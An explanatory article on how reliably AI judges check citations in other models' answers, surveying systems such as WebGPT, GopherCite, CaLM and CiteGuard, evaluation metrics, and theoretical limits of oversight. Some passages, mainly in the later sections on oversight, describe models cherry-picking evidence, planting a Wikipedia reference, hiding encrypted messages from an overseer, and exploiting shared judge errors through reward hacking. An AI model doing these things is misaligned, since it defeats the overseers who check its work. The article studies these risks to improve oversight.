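# Reliability of AI judges in checking the sources of other models' answers

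## What checking another model's sources involves

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, often cite sources in their answers, such as journal articles, court rulings and web pages. Checking these citations takes people a long time, so developers and researchers have begun to give the task to a second language model, called the judge. The judge reads the first model's answer and accepts each citation, rejects it, or gives it a score in between.

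Judges differ in the evidence available to them. A closed-book judge has only the answer and what it learned in training. Other judges receive the text of the cited source, or can search a database and open web pages. Evidence counts as independent grounding when the judge obtains it from outside both the answering model's output and the judge's own weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed afterwards. A catalogue record that the judge fetches itself therefore qualifies, but a quotation supplied by the answering model does not.

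### Four questions about one citation

Suppose a user asks how many moons Saturn has, and a model replies, "Saturn has 146 known moons (Blanc et al., 2025)." The cited work, *Understanding the formation of Saturn's regular moons*, exists and gives a total of 146 moons known as of 2023.

An existence check tests whether the cited work is real and whether the reference identifies it correctly. The Saturn answer passes. If the model had written "Saturn has 293 moons" and cited an article that was never published, the answer would fail because the reader would have no text to compare the claim with. It would fail even though the number is right, since astronomers had counted 293 moons as of June 2026.

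A support check decides whether the cited text backs the claim attached to it. If the answer were changed to "Saturn has 122 moons" and kept its reference, the paper would still exist and would contain the figure 122, but only as the number of irregular moons. A judge that only matched numbers would accept the citation. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, nearly all the cited identifiers were real, but only 37% of the real ones fully supported the claim beside them.

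People made this kind of error long before language models did. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later writers cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, writers had acknowledged in fewer than a fifth of the citations that the letter covered only hospital settings.

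Checking whether a source supports a claim is narrower than checking whether the claim is true. Fact-checking compares a claim with any available evidence. *RefVerifier* (2026), which describes a tool to help reviewers of scientific manuscripts, defines the task as checking whether the cited source supports the claim, regardless of what other sources say. For example, the claim "Saturn has 293 moons" is true, but it fails this check when the citation is to Blanc and colleagues, because that source does not support it.

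The original answer, by contrast, passes the existence and support checks but is out of date. The University of British Columbia's release *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025) announced that astronomers had added 128 moons to Saturn's count in March 2025. NASA's *Saturn Moons* page lists the resulting total of 274, and later discoveries raised it to 293. Rereading the cited paper will not reveal these additions. Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) makes the same point about laws, technical standards and retracted science, where the text as first published contains the same error as the answer and only a later correction or retraction notice reveals it.

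The last check is provenance, meaning where the answer actually came from. With "as of 2023" added, the original sentence passes on existence, support and currency. But the model may have produced the number 146 from its training, then searched for a paper containing it and cited that paper. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as "a promise about provenance", and in that case the citation would break the promise.

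*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for citing a document that did not influence the statement it is cited for. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies documents to the model before it answers. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Some systems fail this test by design because they write the whole answer before looking for sources. The finished text can be identical whether or not the document affected it, so a judge that sees only the text cannot tell which happened.

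Adding a fitting reference after answering does little harm when the reader only wants to know how many moons a planet has. It matters more when readers cannot easily judge the source themselves. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and a citation that looks right may hide that the model drew its answer from its own prior associations.

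### Why models get this job

The most obvious reason to have a model check sources is the number of citations. Fang and colleagues report that the average paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. They also interviewed reviewers and found that they check citations selectively and treat the task as a low priority. AI systems that write long research reports produce citations even faster. A single report in the test set of *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) contains 624 pairs of claim and source. Each pair needs a verdict on whether the source is relevant and another on whether it supports the claim, for a total of 1,248 verdicts.

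Checking large numbers of citations by hand takes a lot of work. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran software over the reference lists of 56,381 computer science papers, and the software flagged 2,530 citations as suspect. Sixteen people then needed about a month to review these, mainly to check whether the works existed, which is usually quicker than checking whether each work supports the claim it is cited for.

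Developers also need verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no simple program can score the answers, a judge often does, and its verdict becomes the reward. A person could not score them fast enough. The judge's errors also matter more in training, because the answering model can learn to exploit any error the judge makes consistently.

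Some developers also expect to depend on AI judges as systems become more capable. In Google DeepMind's plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities outgrow those of its overseer, especially at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, their approach therefore uses AI for part of the oversight instead of relying on humans alone.

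### How a model writes a reference without looking one up

A language model produces text piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without consulting a document. Training leaves statistical associations in the weights rather than a catalogue of publications, and these associations are strong for material that occurred often and weak for the rest. A bibliographic reference has a fixed form (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages), and a model can fill in every part with something likely whether or not the combination belongs to a real work.

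In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. It returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page range. The article does not exist. Some of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal name belong to separate real publications, while the rest of the title and the numbers have no source.

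Models invent references outright less often than they get the details of real ones wrong. When Niimi had the same model produce 100 computer science references, 15 were entirely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and the other 68 pointed to real papers but had some details wrong. Accuracy rose with a work's citation count, a rough proxy for how often it appears in training text. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other details, and years were the least reliable. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) likewise classes only 6% of the bad references it collected from a range of models as outright fabrications, and most of the others as distorted versions of real works. An existence check must therefore establish whether the details match, as well as whether a similar work exists.

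*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for why a model fills in a citation detail it doesn't know instead of leaving it blank. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The page numbers of an obscure article are a similar kind of fact. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Developers also train models on which answers people prefer, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds the suspicion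 that this training may reward an answer for looking well sourced.

A system with retrieval runs a search, places the passages it finds in the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them and mark which passage each sentence relies on. The model can then copy a reference instead of composing one, so wholly invented works should become less common. But the model still writes the text, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that it can garble an author or a date while processing search results, even when connected to a database. The search may also return the wrong document, or the model may cite the right one for something it does not contain. Researchers have reported failure rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools, even though these tools query a database of cases before answering. Retrieval thus shifts much of the problem from existence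 to support and provenance, which are harder to check.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers usually measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same citations. The table below shows an invented case with 1,000 citations, 950 of them good.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good citation | 931 | 19 | 950 |
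| Bad citation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad citations that the judge passes, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of good citations that it rejects, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Papers often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, which swap meanings depending on whether the researchers count good or bad citations as "positive". Leung and colleagues, for instance, use "false positive" for a bad citation that the judge accepted.

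The judge's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 951 out of 1,000, or 95.1%, even though it misses most of the bad citations. A judge that accepted every citation without checking would score 95.0%.

An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class of citation it describes. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of citations the judge put in that class that belong there, and recall, the share of citations belonging in that class that the judge found. For bad citations, precision is 20 out of 39 and recall is 20 out of 50, which gives an F1 of 0.45. For good citations, the F1 is 0.97, the same as for the judge that accepts everything.

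Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and pₑ is the rate expected if the judge and the humans had each assigned their verdicts at random, in the same proportions as before. In the table, pₒ is 0.951 and pₑ is 0.915, so kappa is 0.42, on a scale where the accept-everything judge scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

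AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the judge gives scores instead of verdicts. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn good citation scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on how common bad citations are, so it does not show how many false alarms a user will face.

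Invalid citations can be rare in published papers. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000. By that count, a judge that accepted every citation would have been about 99.97% accurate. A judge with a false alarm rate of 2%, as in the table, would have rejected about 44,000 good citations in the same collection. Test sets often contain more bad citations than good ones because their makers plant errors on purpose. In the test set of Leung and colleagues, only 18.4% of the citations factually support their claims. A judge's precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision on published papers.

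### What a second model can add

Each check on the Saturn answer requires different evidence. A judge needs a bibliographic record to check whether the paper exists, the paper's text to check whether it supports the claim, something published later to check whether it is still current, and a trace of how the model arrived at its answer to check provenance. A closed-book judge has none of this evidence, except what its parametric knowledge happens to contain.

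Developers train most language models on heavily overlapping collections of web pages, books and articles, so facts missing from one model's training may well be missing from another's. If both models' training text ends in 2024, it will often give Saturn's moon count as 146 and never as 274. The judge then accepts the outdated answer, and both models agree on a false claim. Training on later text does not guarantee a fix. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of those in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models about 161 prominent retracted articles, and each answered "not retracted" more than 80% of the time.

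A judge can still be useful if it learned from the same text as the model it checks. Recognising a false statement can be easier than avoiding one while writing. Kalai and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Two models trained on the same text may also make different mistakes. And when the judge compares a claim with a page it has been given, it relies more on reading than on stored facts. The central question is how much such a judge can add, and when it has to look something up.

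## Proposals for judges and trainers that check and cite sources

Few proposals for checking citations use a closed-book judge, and those that do usually include it only as a baseline. Most either give the judge text supplied by the answering model or let the judge fetch documents itself. The supplied text ranges in quality from paraphrases written from memory to quotations that software guarantees match the page word for word. Even when a quotation is guaranteed to be exact, the answering model has usually chosen which words the judge sees.

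### Quotations chosen by the answering model

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issues commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. When it quotes, the software checks that the words occur on the current page and saves them with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model answers the question from the saved extracts.

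Human labellers compared two answers to the same question, each with its extracts, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons to score an answer by predicting how people would rate it against others. A one-point gap in score corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred its answers to those written by humans using the same browser.

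The extracts spared the labellers from researching each claim themselves. The labellers and the reward model both judged the answer using passages the answering model had picked, so the design depends on those passages representing the evidence fairly. But Nakano and colleagues warn that it encourages the model to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing. They also note that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference for itself. They considered this risk very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow existing links.

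*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that writes a claim, the title of a document found through Google Search, and a quotation from that document. GopherCite made quotation stricter, because software can restrict the model to wording that occurs in the document while it writes the quotation. Software could not judge whether the claim was a plausible reply, or whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole claim was true, so human raters did.

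GopherCite's reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 rated pairs of answers to predict which answer people preferred. As a side task, it also predicted whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Its preference score was used to rank candidate answers and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Leung and colleagues describe this reward as the yes-or-no output of a dedicated support model, but Menick and colleagues, who built GopherCite, report that support affects the reward only indirectly, through the raters' preferences and the side task. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could not detect whether the next sentence reversed the quotation's meaning.

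On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported when the reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, compared with 50% when the system gave its first answer. Reference answers prepared by people scored 84%. On 121 questions that needed longer explanations, the best version scored 67%. Letting the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low, which it did for about 30% of the questions, raised the 80% and 67% results to roughly 90% and 80%.

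A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported this with a genuine quotation from a page reporting the company's slogan. A correct answer would have been harder to support, because a search is unlikely to find a page saying that the drink does not give people wings.

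### Debate with checked quotations

Both research teams suggested debate as a remedy for one-sided evidence. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters presented arguments and quotations over three rounds. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

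The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer was right in half of the cases. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
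| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study of people who had read the stories. Consultancy is the arrangement most like an ordinary cited answer, because one model selects all the evidence. A model judge gained little from consultancy. Judges became less accurate when the researchers made consultants more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

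The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate without the quotations and more accurate with the quotations alone. Even with exact matching, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Human judges still chose wrongly in 12% of debates, and in two-thirds of those cases the debater defending the right answer had quoted poorly, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the question.

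This design assumes that the judge cannot read the source but that trustworthy software can search it for the judge. The design's advantage may depend on the judge's lack of access. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and does little when the judge has the same information. For checking citations, then, debate may help mainly by getting the relevant parts of a source to a judge that has not read it.

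### A model that marks its own support

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, built a system that needs no separate judge when it answers. The model writes special marks into its own output. One of them calls for a search, which returns several passages. The model drafts a continuation from each passage and marks whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the draft fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the result is. The system then ranks the drafts by a score:

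score = p + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the draft itself, and the other terms measure how much probability it gives to the favourable marks. Users can change the weights without retraining the model. A higher weight on support made citations more precise but the writing less fluent.

Asai and colleagues collected between 4,000 and 20,000 example verdicts of each type from GPT-4 and used them to train a critic, which agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. The critic then added marks to a training set of 150,000 examples, and the final model learned from this set to write text and marks together. A consistent error in GPT-4's verdicts on support could therefore pass through the critic into the final model. In a small check, human annotators found that the marks mostly matched their own assessments.

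On a set of ambiguous questions, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 70% for citation precision and 71% for recall. Precision measures how often a citation helps support the statement it is attached to, and recall measures how often a statement is supported by its citations. Llama 2, the model it was built from, scored 2% for precision and 4% for recall when given retrieved passages but none of this training. An automatic classifier produced these scores, so they too depend on a model's judgement of support.

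Self-RAG assumes that the relevant passages are available while the model writes. The passages come from outside the model, but the same model writes each claim and checks it. If it misreads a passage while writing, it may misread it again while checking.

### Judges that cite evidence for their verdicts

A judge's verdict is easier to check if the judge shows the evidence for it. Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, trained three judges to do this, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A REC judge receives the task another model was given, that model's output and a criterion such as completeness or faithfulness to the supplied material. It returns a rating and an explanation supported by passages copied from the material. In other modes, it adds citations, either after each claim or at the end, to an answer that another model wrote from retrieved articles.

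The training set contains about 140,000 items, covering ratings, comparisons, citations and general instructions. Another model generated some of them, and its judgements agreed with human labellers' 86% of the time. The researchers discarded generated items that were in the wrong format or whose citations did not appear word for word in the material.

Twelve machine-learning experts tested the judges by checking their verdicts on summaries of 50 customer-service conversations. The experts marked each rating and explanation as right or wrong and listed the passages they would have cited. The table shows the results for faithfulness. Citation F1 measures the overlap between the passages the judge cited and those that both assigned experts chose.

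| Judge | Ratings correct | Explanations correct | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | 0.59 |
| REC-70B | 97% | 98% | 0.63 |

The four judges rated almost equally well but differed widely in how well they cited evidence. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge cited the right passage. However, a judge can get a low F1 for citing an adequate passage that the experts did not choose. REC-70B had a citation F1 of only 0.50 when judging whether summaries followed instructions, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary Llama model, partly because the REC judges tended to cite more sentences than the experts did.

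Someone also has to check the judge's citations. Software can confirm that a quoted passage exists, and Hsu and colleagues used it this way to filter their training data, but it can't confirm that the passage justifies the verdict. People checked that in their test. In everyday use the reader has to do it, but only needs to compare the explanation with a short passage instead of a whole conversation. If another model did the checking, its work would need checking too, and it might misread the passage the same way the judge did.

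REC assumes that the judge already has all the material it needs. The judge quotes its evidence from that material, so its citations cannot reveal that the material is out of date or missing an important document.

### Why a judge that remembers less may check better

CaLM takes the opposite approach to giving a judge more knowledge. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CaLM*, check a large model's answer with a smaller model that sees only the documents the answer cites. The procedure has five steps:

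1. A search program ranks passages by their relevance to the question.
2. The large model reads the top five and writes an answer that cites some of them.
3. The smaller model answers the same question from the cited passages alone.
4. A program measures how many word pairs the two answers share, and accepts the large model's answer if the overlap is high enough.
5. Otherwise, the program keeps the statements and passages on which the answers agree, adds new passages, and asks the large model to try again. It allows up to four rounds.

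Forgetting facts can help a model check citations. Suppose the large model answers that Saturn has 274 moons but cites a paper that gives 146. A second model that learned the figure 274 in training might give the same answer without noticing that the paper does not contain it. A model that had never learned the figure would have to rely on the paper and answer 146, which would expose the bad citation.

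To test the idea, Hsu and colleagues gave models of different sizes passages that contained about 27%, 56% or 78% of the required answers. Within each model family, the smaller models usually improved more relative to their starting scores as the passages got better. This may be partly because a model that starts from a lower score shows a larger relative gain for the same number of points.

Their comparison of different verifiers gives more direct evidence. They used Google's text-unicorn as the large model and questions that had lists of answers. The score is the average of precision and recall for both answers and citations.

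| Verifier | What it read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | Cited passages | 26.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | Cited passages | 27.5 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | Cited passages | 26.4 |
| text-unicorn itself | Cited passages | 27.2 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | Everything the large model read | 25.6 |

The medium-sized verifier did best, so having less memorized knowledge helps only while the model can still read well. Which passages the verifier read mattered more than its size. Showing the 13-billion-parameter model every passage removed about two-thirds of its benefit, probably because it could then find an answer in passages that the large model had not cited.

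Text-unicorn still achieved most of the gain when it served as its own verifier. Shared training evidently does not make a check useless if the judge has to work from the cited text. But the scores measure the final answers after several rounds of revision, not how many bad citations the verifier caught. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the answering model and the verifier may invent the same thing.

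CaLM assumes that a search program has supplied a pool of trustworthy passages. Agreement between the two models can show that an answer follows from its citations, but not that the cited passages are correct.

### Letting the judge search

The most independently grounded design lets the judge search for sources itself. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) first tested how well GPT-4o could recognise correct citations in scientific writing without searching. Given abstracts, it accepted only 16 to 17% of the correct citations, and given full papers, 36 to 38%. Every citation it accepted was correct, so all its errors were rejections of correct citations. The researchers attribute these errors partly to the model's sensitivity to small differences in terminology and its lack of specialist knowledge.

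CiteGuard checks a citation by giving a judge the passage without it and asking the judge to find the missing paper. The judge can search titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and rank the results by relevance or citation count. It can also search for phrases inside papers and ask for the sentences around the passage. The last two abilities were the main additions to an earlier system, CiteAgent, which often had to open a paper's PDF and failed when the file was unavailable.

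The main test used 130 passages from computer science papers, each with one missing citation. With GPT-4o, CiteGuard found the original reference 45% of the time, compared with 35% for CiteAgent. CiteGuard scored 68% with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and 34% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Humans scored 69%. Judges with the same access to sources can therefore perform very differently depending on the model that runs them. On 20 biomedical passages, CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 found 28% of the references, compared with 60% on the computer science passages.

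More than one paper may support the same claim, so failing to find the original reference is not always an error. Choi and colleagues had experts assess the alternatives that CiteGuard suggested. Counting suitable alternatives as correct raised the result for Kimi-K2's first suggestion from 60% to 72%. A judge that rejected every citation it would not have chosen itself would therefore reject many suitable ones.

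CiteGuard depends on the database including the right paper and, for searches inside papers, its text. Unlike CaLM, it can find a source that the answering model never mentioned. It still has to judge what to search for and which result fits the claim.

### Rubrics for long research reports

GopherCite's reward model was an early substitute for costly human oversight. Once trained on human ratings, it could score new answers without a person rating each one. Shah and colleagues call their AI-assisted supervision "amplified oversight". They would use it to supervise the model better, train the model on the results, and then work out which tasks need supervision most. They also want monitors that watch the model after training, but warn against training the model on a monitor's verdicts, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

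In the plan's separate discussion of preventing misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who test safeguards from those who build them, to reduce shared blind spots. A judge trained on much the same data as the answering model lacks some of that separation.

Recent training systems for deep-research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, rely heavily on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to score a report. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and training raises the weighted total. The judge receives the report and the criterion, but the scoring rule does not require the text of the cited sources. This may be enough to check whether a report covers a required point, but not whether a citation supports it.

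*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores citations separately. Its reward is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

where the citation term measures the quality of the citations claim by claim, and the search term rewards sufficient use of search tools. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a report with worthless citations can still earn 0.8. Correct formatting counts for as much as good citations.

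In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) connect the rubric more closely to the sources. Before training, a model breaks each question into statements with blanks for the facts the agent has to find. For the question "In which city was the astronomer who discovered Titan born?", the statements would be "[astronomer] discovered Titan" and "[astronomer] was born in [city]". A judge first checks that the agent's response names Christiaan Huygens and The Hague. It then checks whether the cited pages support the completed statements. Finally, a program checks that the supported statements connect to the final answer, so that the agent cannot earn credit for true but irrelevant facts.

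The judge reads the cited pages from the record of what the agent's search tools returned. The agent cannot change the wording in this record, but it decides which pages to open and which to cite. The tool for opening pages returns only the first 10,000 characters, so the judge may never see a qualification further down the page. The system considers at most 20 links per answer to stop agents from padding their answers with them.

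The final reward also depends on an answer key:

R = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × C

A is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. C is the share of statements that passed all the checks, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, however well the agent cites it, and 0.7 for a right answer with no supported statements. The key is a check independent of the agent and the pages it chose, but developers have keys only for questions whose answers they already know.

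Leung and colleagues study a rubric for grading reports without an answer key. A program tests whether each cited link opens, and the judge decides separately whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In one of their examples, a report calls the Taylor series "a finite sum of terms" and cites a calculus textbook. The citation passes on relevance because the textbook covers the topic, but fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. The design assumes that the judge can consult the cited page, and in their tests some cheaper models did this about as well as expensive ones.

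## Theoretical limits on checking without an independent source

### The informed oversight problem

A more capable judge does not necessarily have more evidence. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this difficulty as the "informed oversight" problem of how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately assess what it does. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a system that learns from human novels to write original ones. Even if the system were much less intelligent than the person rating its work, it could get away with copying a novel by rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. A person comparing the two books side by side would easily notice the copying.

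Following Christiano, Taylor et al. write that some bad actions are "easier to execute than they are to detect". Plagiarism is one example. In the 2017 conference talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that detecting plagiarism often requires "scouring a larger pool of source texts". The writer needs only one book to copy from, but the overseer doesn't have that book or know which one it was.

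The original claim is only that plagiarism might be hard to check for, since an overseer with a large enough library and enough time could find the copied novel. Taylor et al. add a less realistic example in which searching would not help. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second checks whether the first is hiding messages to a third in the images' lowest-order bits, which should be random. The first system encrypts its messages with the third system's public key. Without the matching private key, the second system cannot tell the encrypted messages from random bits, however intelligent it is.

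Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with its work. For a novel, the report could list the books it copies from or refers to, much like the references in a cited answer. The training would have to reward an honest report even when it lowered the score of the work, for instance by admitting plagiarism. Taylor et al. left open how to do this, and what a report should contain if the overseer has not thought of every possible offence. Saunders offers a partial solution in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, but it assumes a known set of advice that always includes something that would expose the concealment. For a plagiarised novel, the title of the copied book would be enough. A closed-book judge of citations has only the references that the answering model gave.

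### The argument against closed-book checking

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A closed-book judge's verdict depends only on the answer's text and the judge's weights.
2. The same text can have different origins.
3. The judge therefore cannot tell, in a single case, which of those origins the text had.

The first premise follows from the definition of a closed-book judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) represents the verdict of a judge with a fixed context as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged and C is the material supplied with it. The judge's weights are part of J. For a closed-book judge, C contains only instructions, which are the same for every answer. Many models generate words partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, but the probability that it accepts the answer depends only on the answer's text and the judge's weights.

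The Saturn answer illustrates the second premise. The model can produce identical text whether it takes the figure 146 from the cited paper or recalls the figure and adds the citation afterwards.

Let a be the probability that the judge accepts this text as coming from the paper. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − a if the model used the paper, and with probability a if it answered from memory. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

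Suppose 1,000 answers contain this exact sentence and reference, 700 of them based on the paper and 300 on memory. A judge that sees only the text cannot tell which are which, even if it knows that 70% of such answers came from the paper. It can expect to be right at most 700 times, by accepting them all.

However, different origins often leave different traces in the text. If an answer repeats a misprint found in only one paper, the model probably drew on that paper or a copy of it. Invented references may also look less natural than real ones. The argument applies in full only when both origins were equally likely to produce the text. This condition holds in the cat-picture example because of the encryption, but it need not hold for ordinary prose.

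### What a judge can remember

The main objection is that the judge's weights contain information about published works. If a famous paper had never existed, the judge's training text would have been different, and so would its weights. The judge can therefore respond differently to a famous paper and an invented one without looking anything up. In Niimi's tests, GPT-4.1 reproduced the records of highly cited papers almost word for word, which suggests that this memory can be detailed.

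Memory can also help a judge check a reference it has never seen. A judge that has memorized a journal's founding date can reject an article supposedly published there before that date. It might also detect that a volume number does not fit the year.

A paper published after the judge's training could not have affected its weights, so the judge will treat a reference to it exactly as it would if the paper did not exist. The judge may also fail to recognise an obscure older paper that appeared only once or twice in its training text. Suppose a judge does not recognise 400 references, of which 300 are real and 100 are invented, and all look equally plausible. Accepting them all means wrongly accepting 100 invented references, and rejecting them all means wrongly rejecting 300 real ones. Accepting half at random would mean wrongly accepting about 50 and wrongly rejecting about 150.

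Overlapping training data further limits a judge that checks references from memory. A judge trained on much the same text as the answering model will remember little about rarely mentioned works, whose references the answering model is most likely to get wrong. Its memory is therefore most useful for checking references that the answering model is already likely to get right. The chance that both models accept the same false claim depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

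The judge's memory and its access to the cited text determine how far the argument applies to each of the four questions about a citation.

| Question | Closed-book judge | Judge with the cited text |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Applies to works it does not remember | Does not apply if the text came from an independent source |
| Does the work support the claim? | Applies unless it remembers the relevant content | Does not apply |
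| Is the information current? | Applies to changes it does not remember, including all those after its training | Still applies unless the text mentions the change |
| Did the answer come from the work? | Applies even to famous works | Still applies |

The argument is strongest when the judge is checking where an answer came from. In training, the judge may have learned a lot about Saturn and even about the cited paper, but it learned nothing about how another model later produced a particular answer. Giving the judge the paper's text does not help, because the text contains the number 146 whether or not the other model read it.

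When a judge checks whether a source supports an answer, access to the cited text can remove this limit. A paper that reports 122 moons and one that reports 146 are different inputs, so the judge can give different verdicts. The judge has the evidence it needs, though it may still misread the paper.

### Errors that all judges share

Using several judges might seem to solve the problem, since a developer could treat disagreement between them as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. They describe each judge's score for an answer as a sum:

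score = true quality + offset + error

The judges' scores must first be put on a common scale. A judge's offset reflects how lenient or strict it is on a given question and is the same for every answer to that question. The error varies between answers and averages zero over the possible answers.

In the invented example below, three judges score three equally likely answers to the same question. All the offsets are zero. The last two columns give two sets of true qualities, either of which would explain the scores.

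| Answer | Scores from the three judges | Average score | True quality if the judges share no error | True quality if they share a large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If the three judges share no error, answer A is the best, and the small differences between their scores cancel out in the average. If they do share an error, all three judges overrate A by about 4 points and underrate C by about as much. This could happen if A cited an invented paper with a convincing title and C cited a real paper that none of the judges had seen. Under either explanation, each judge's errors average zero across the answers, so we cannot tell from the scores which answer is best.

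The proof uses the same trick for any set of scores. Choose any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(true quality + h) + offset + (error − h) = true quality + offset + error

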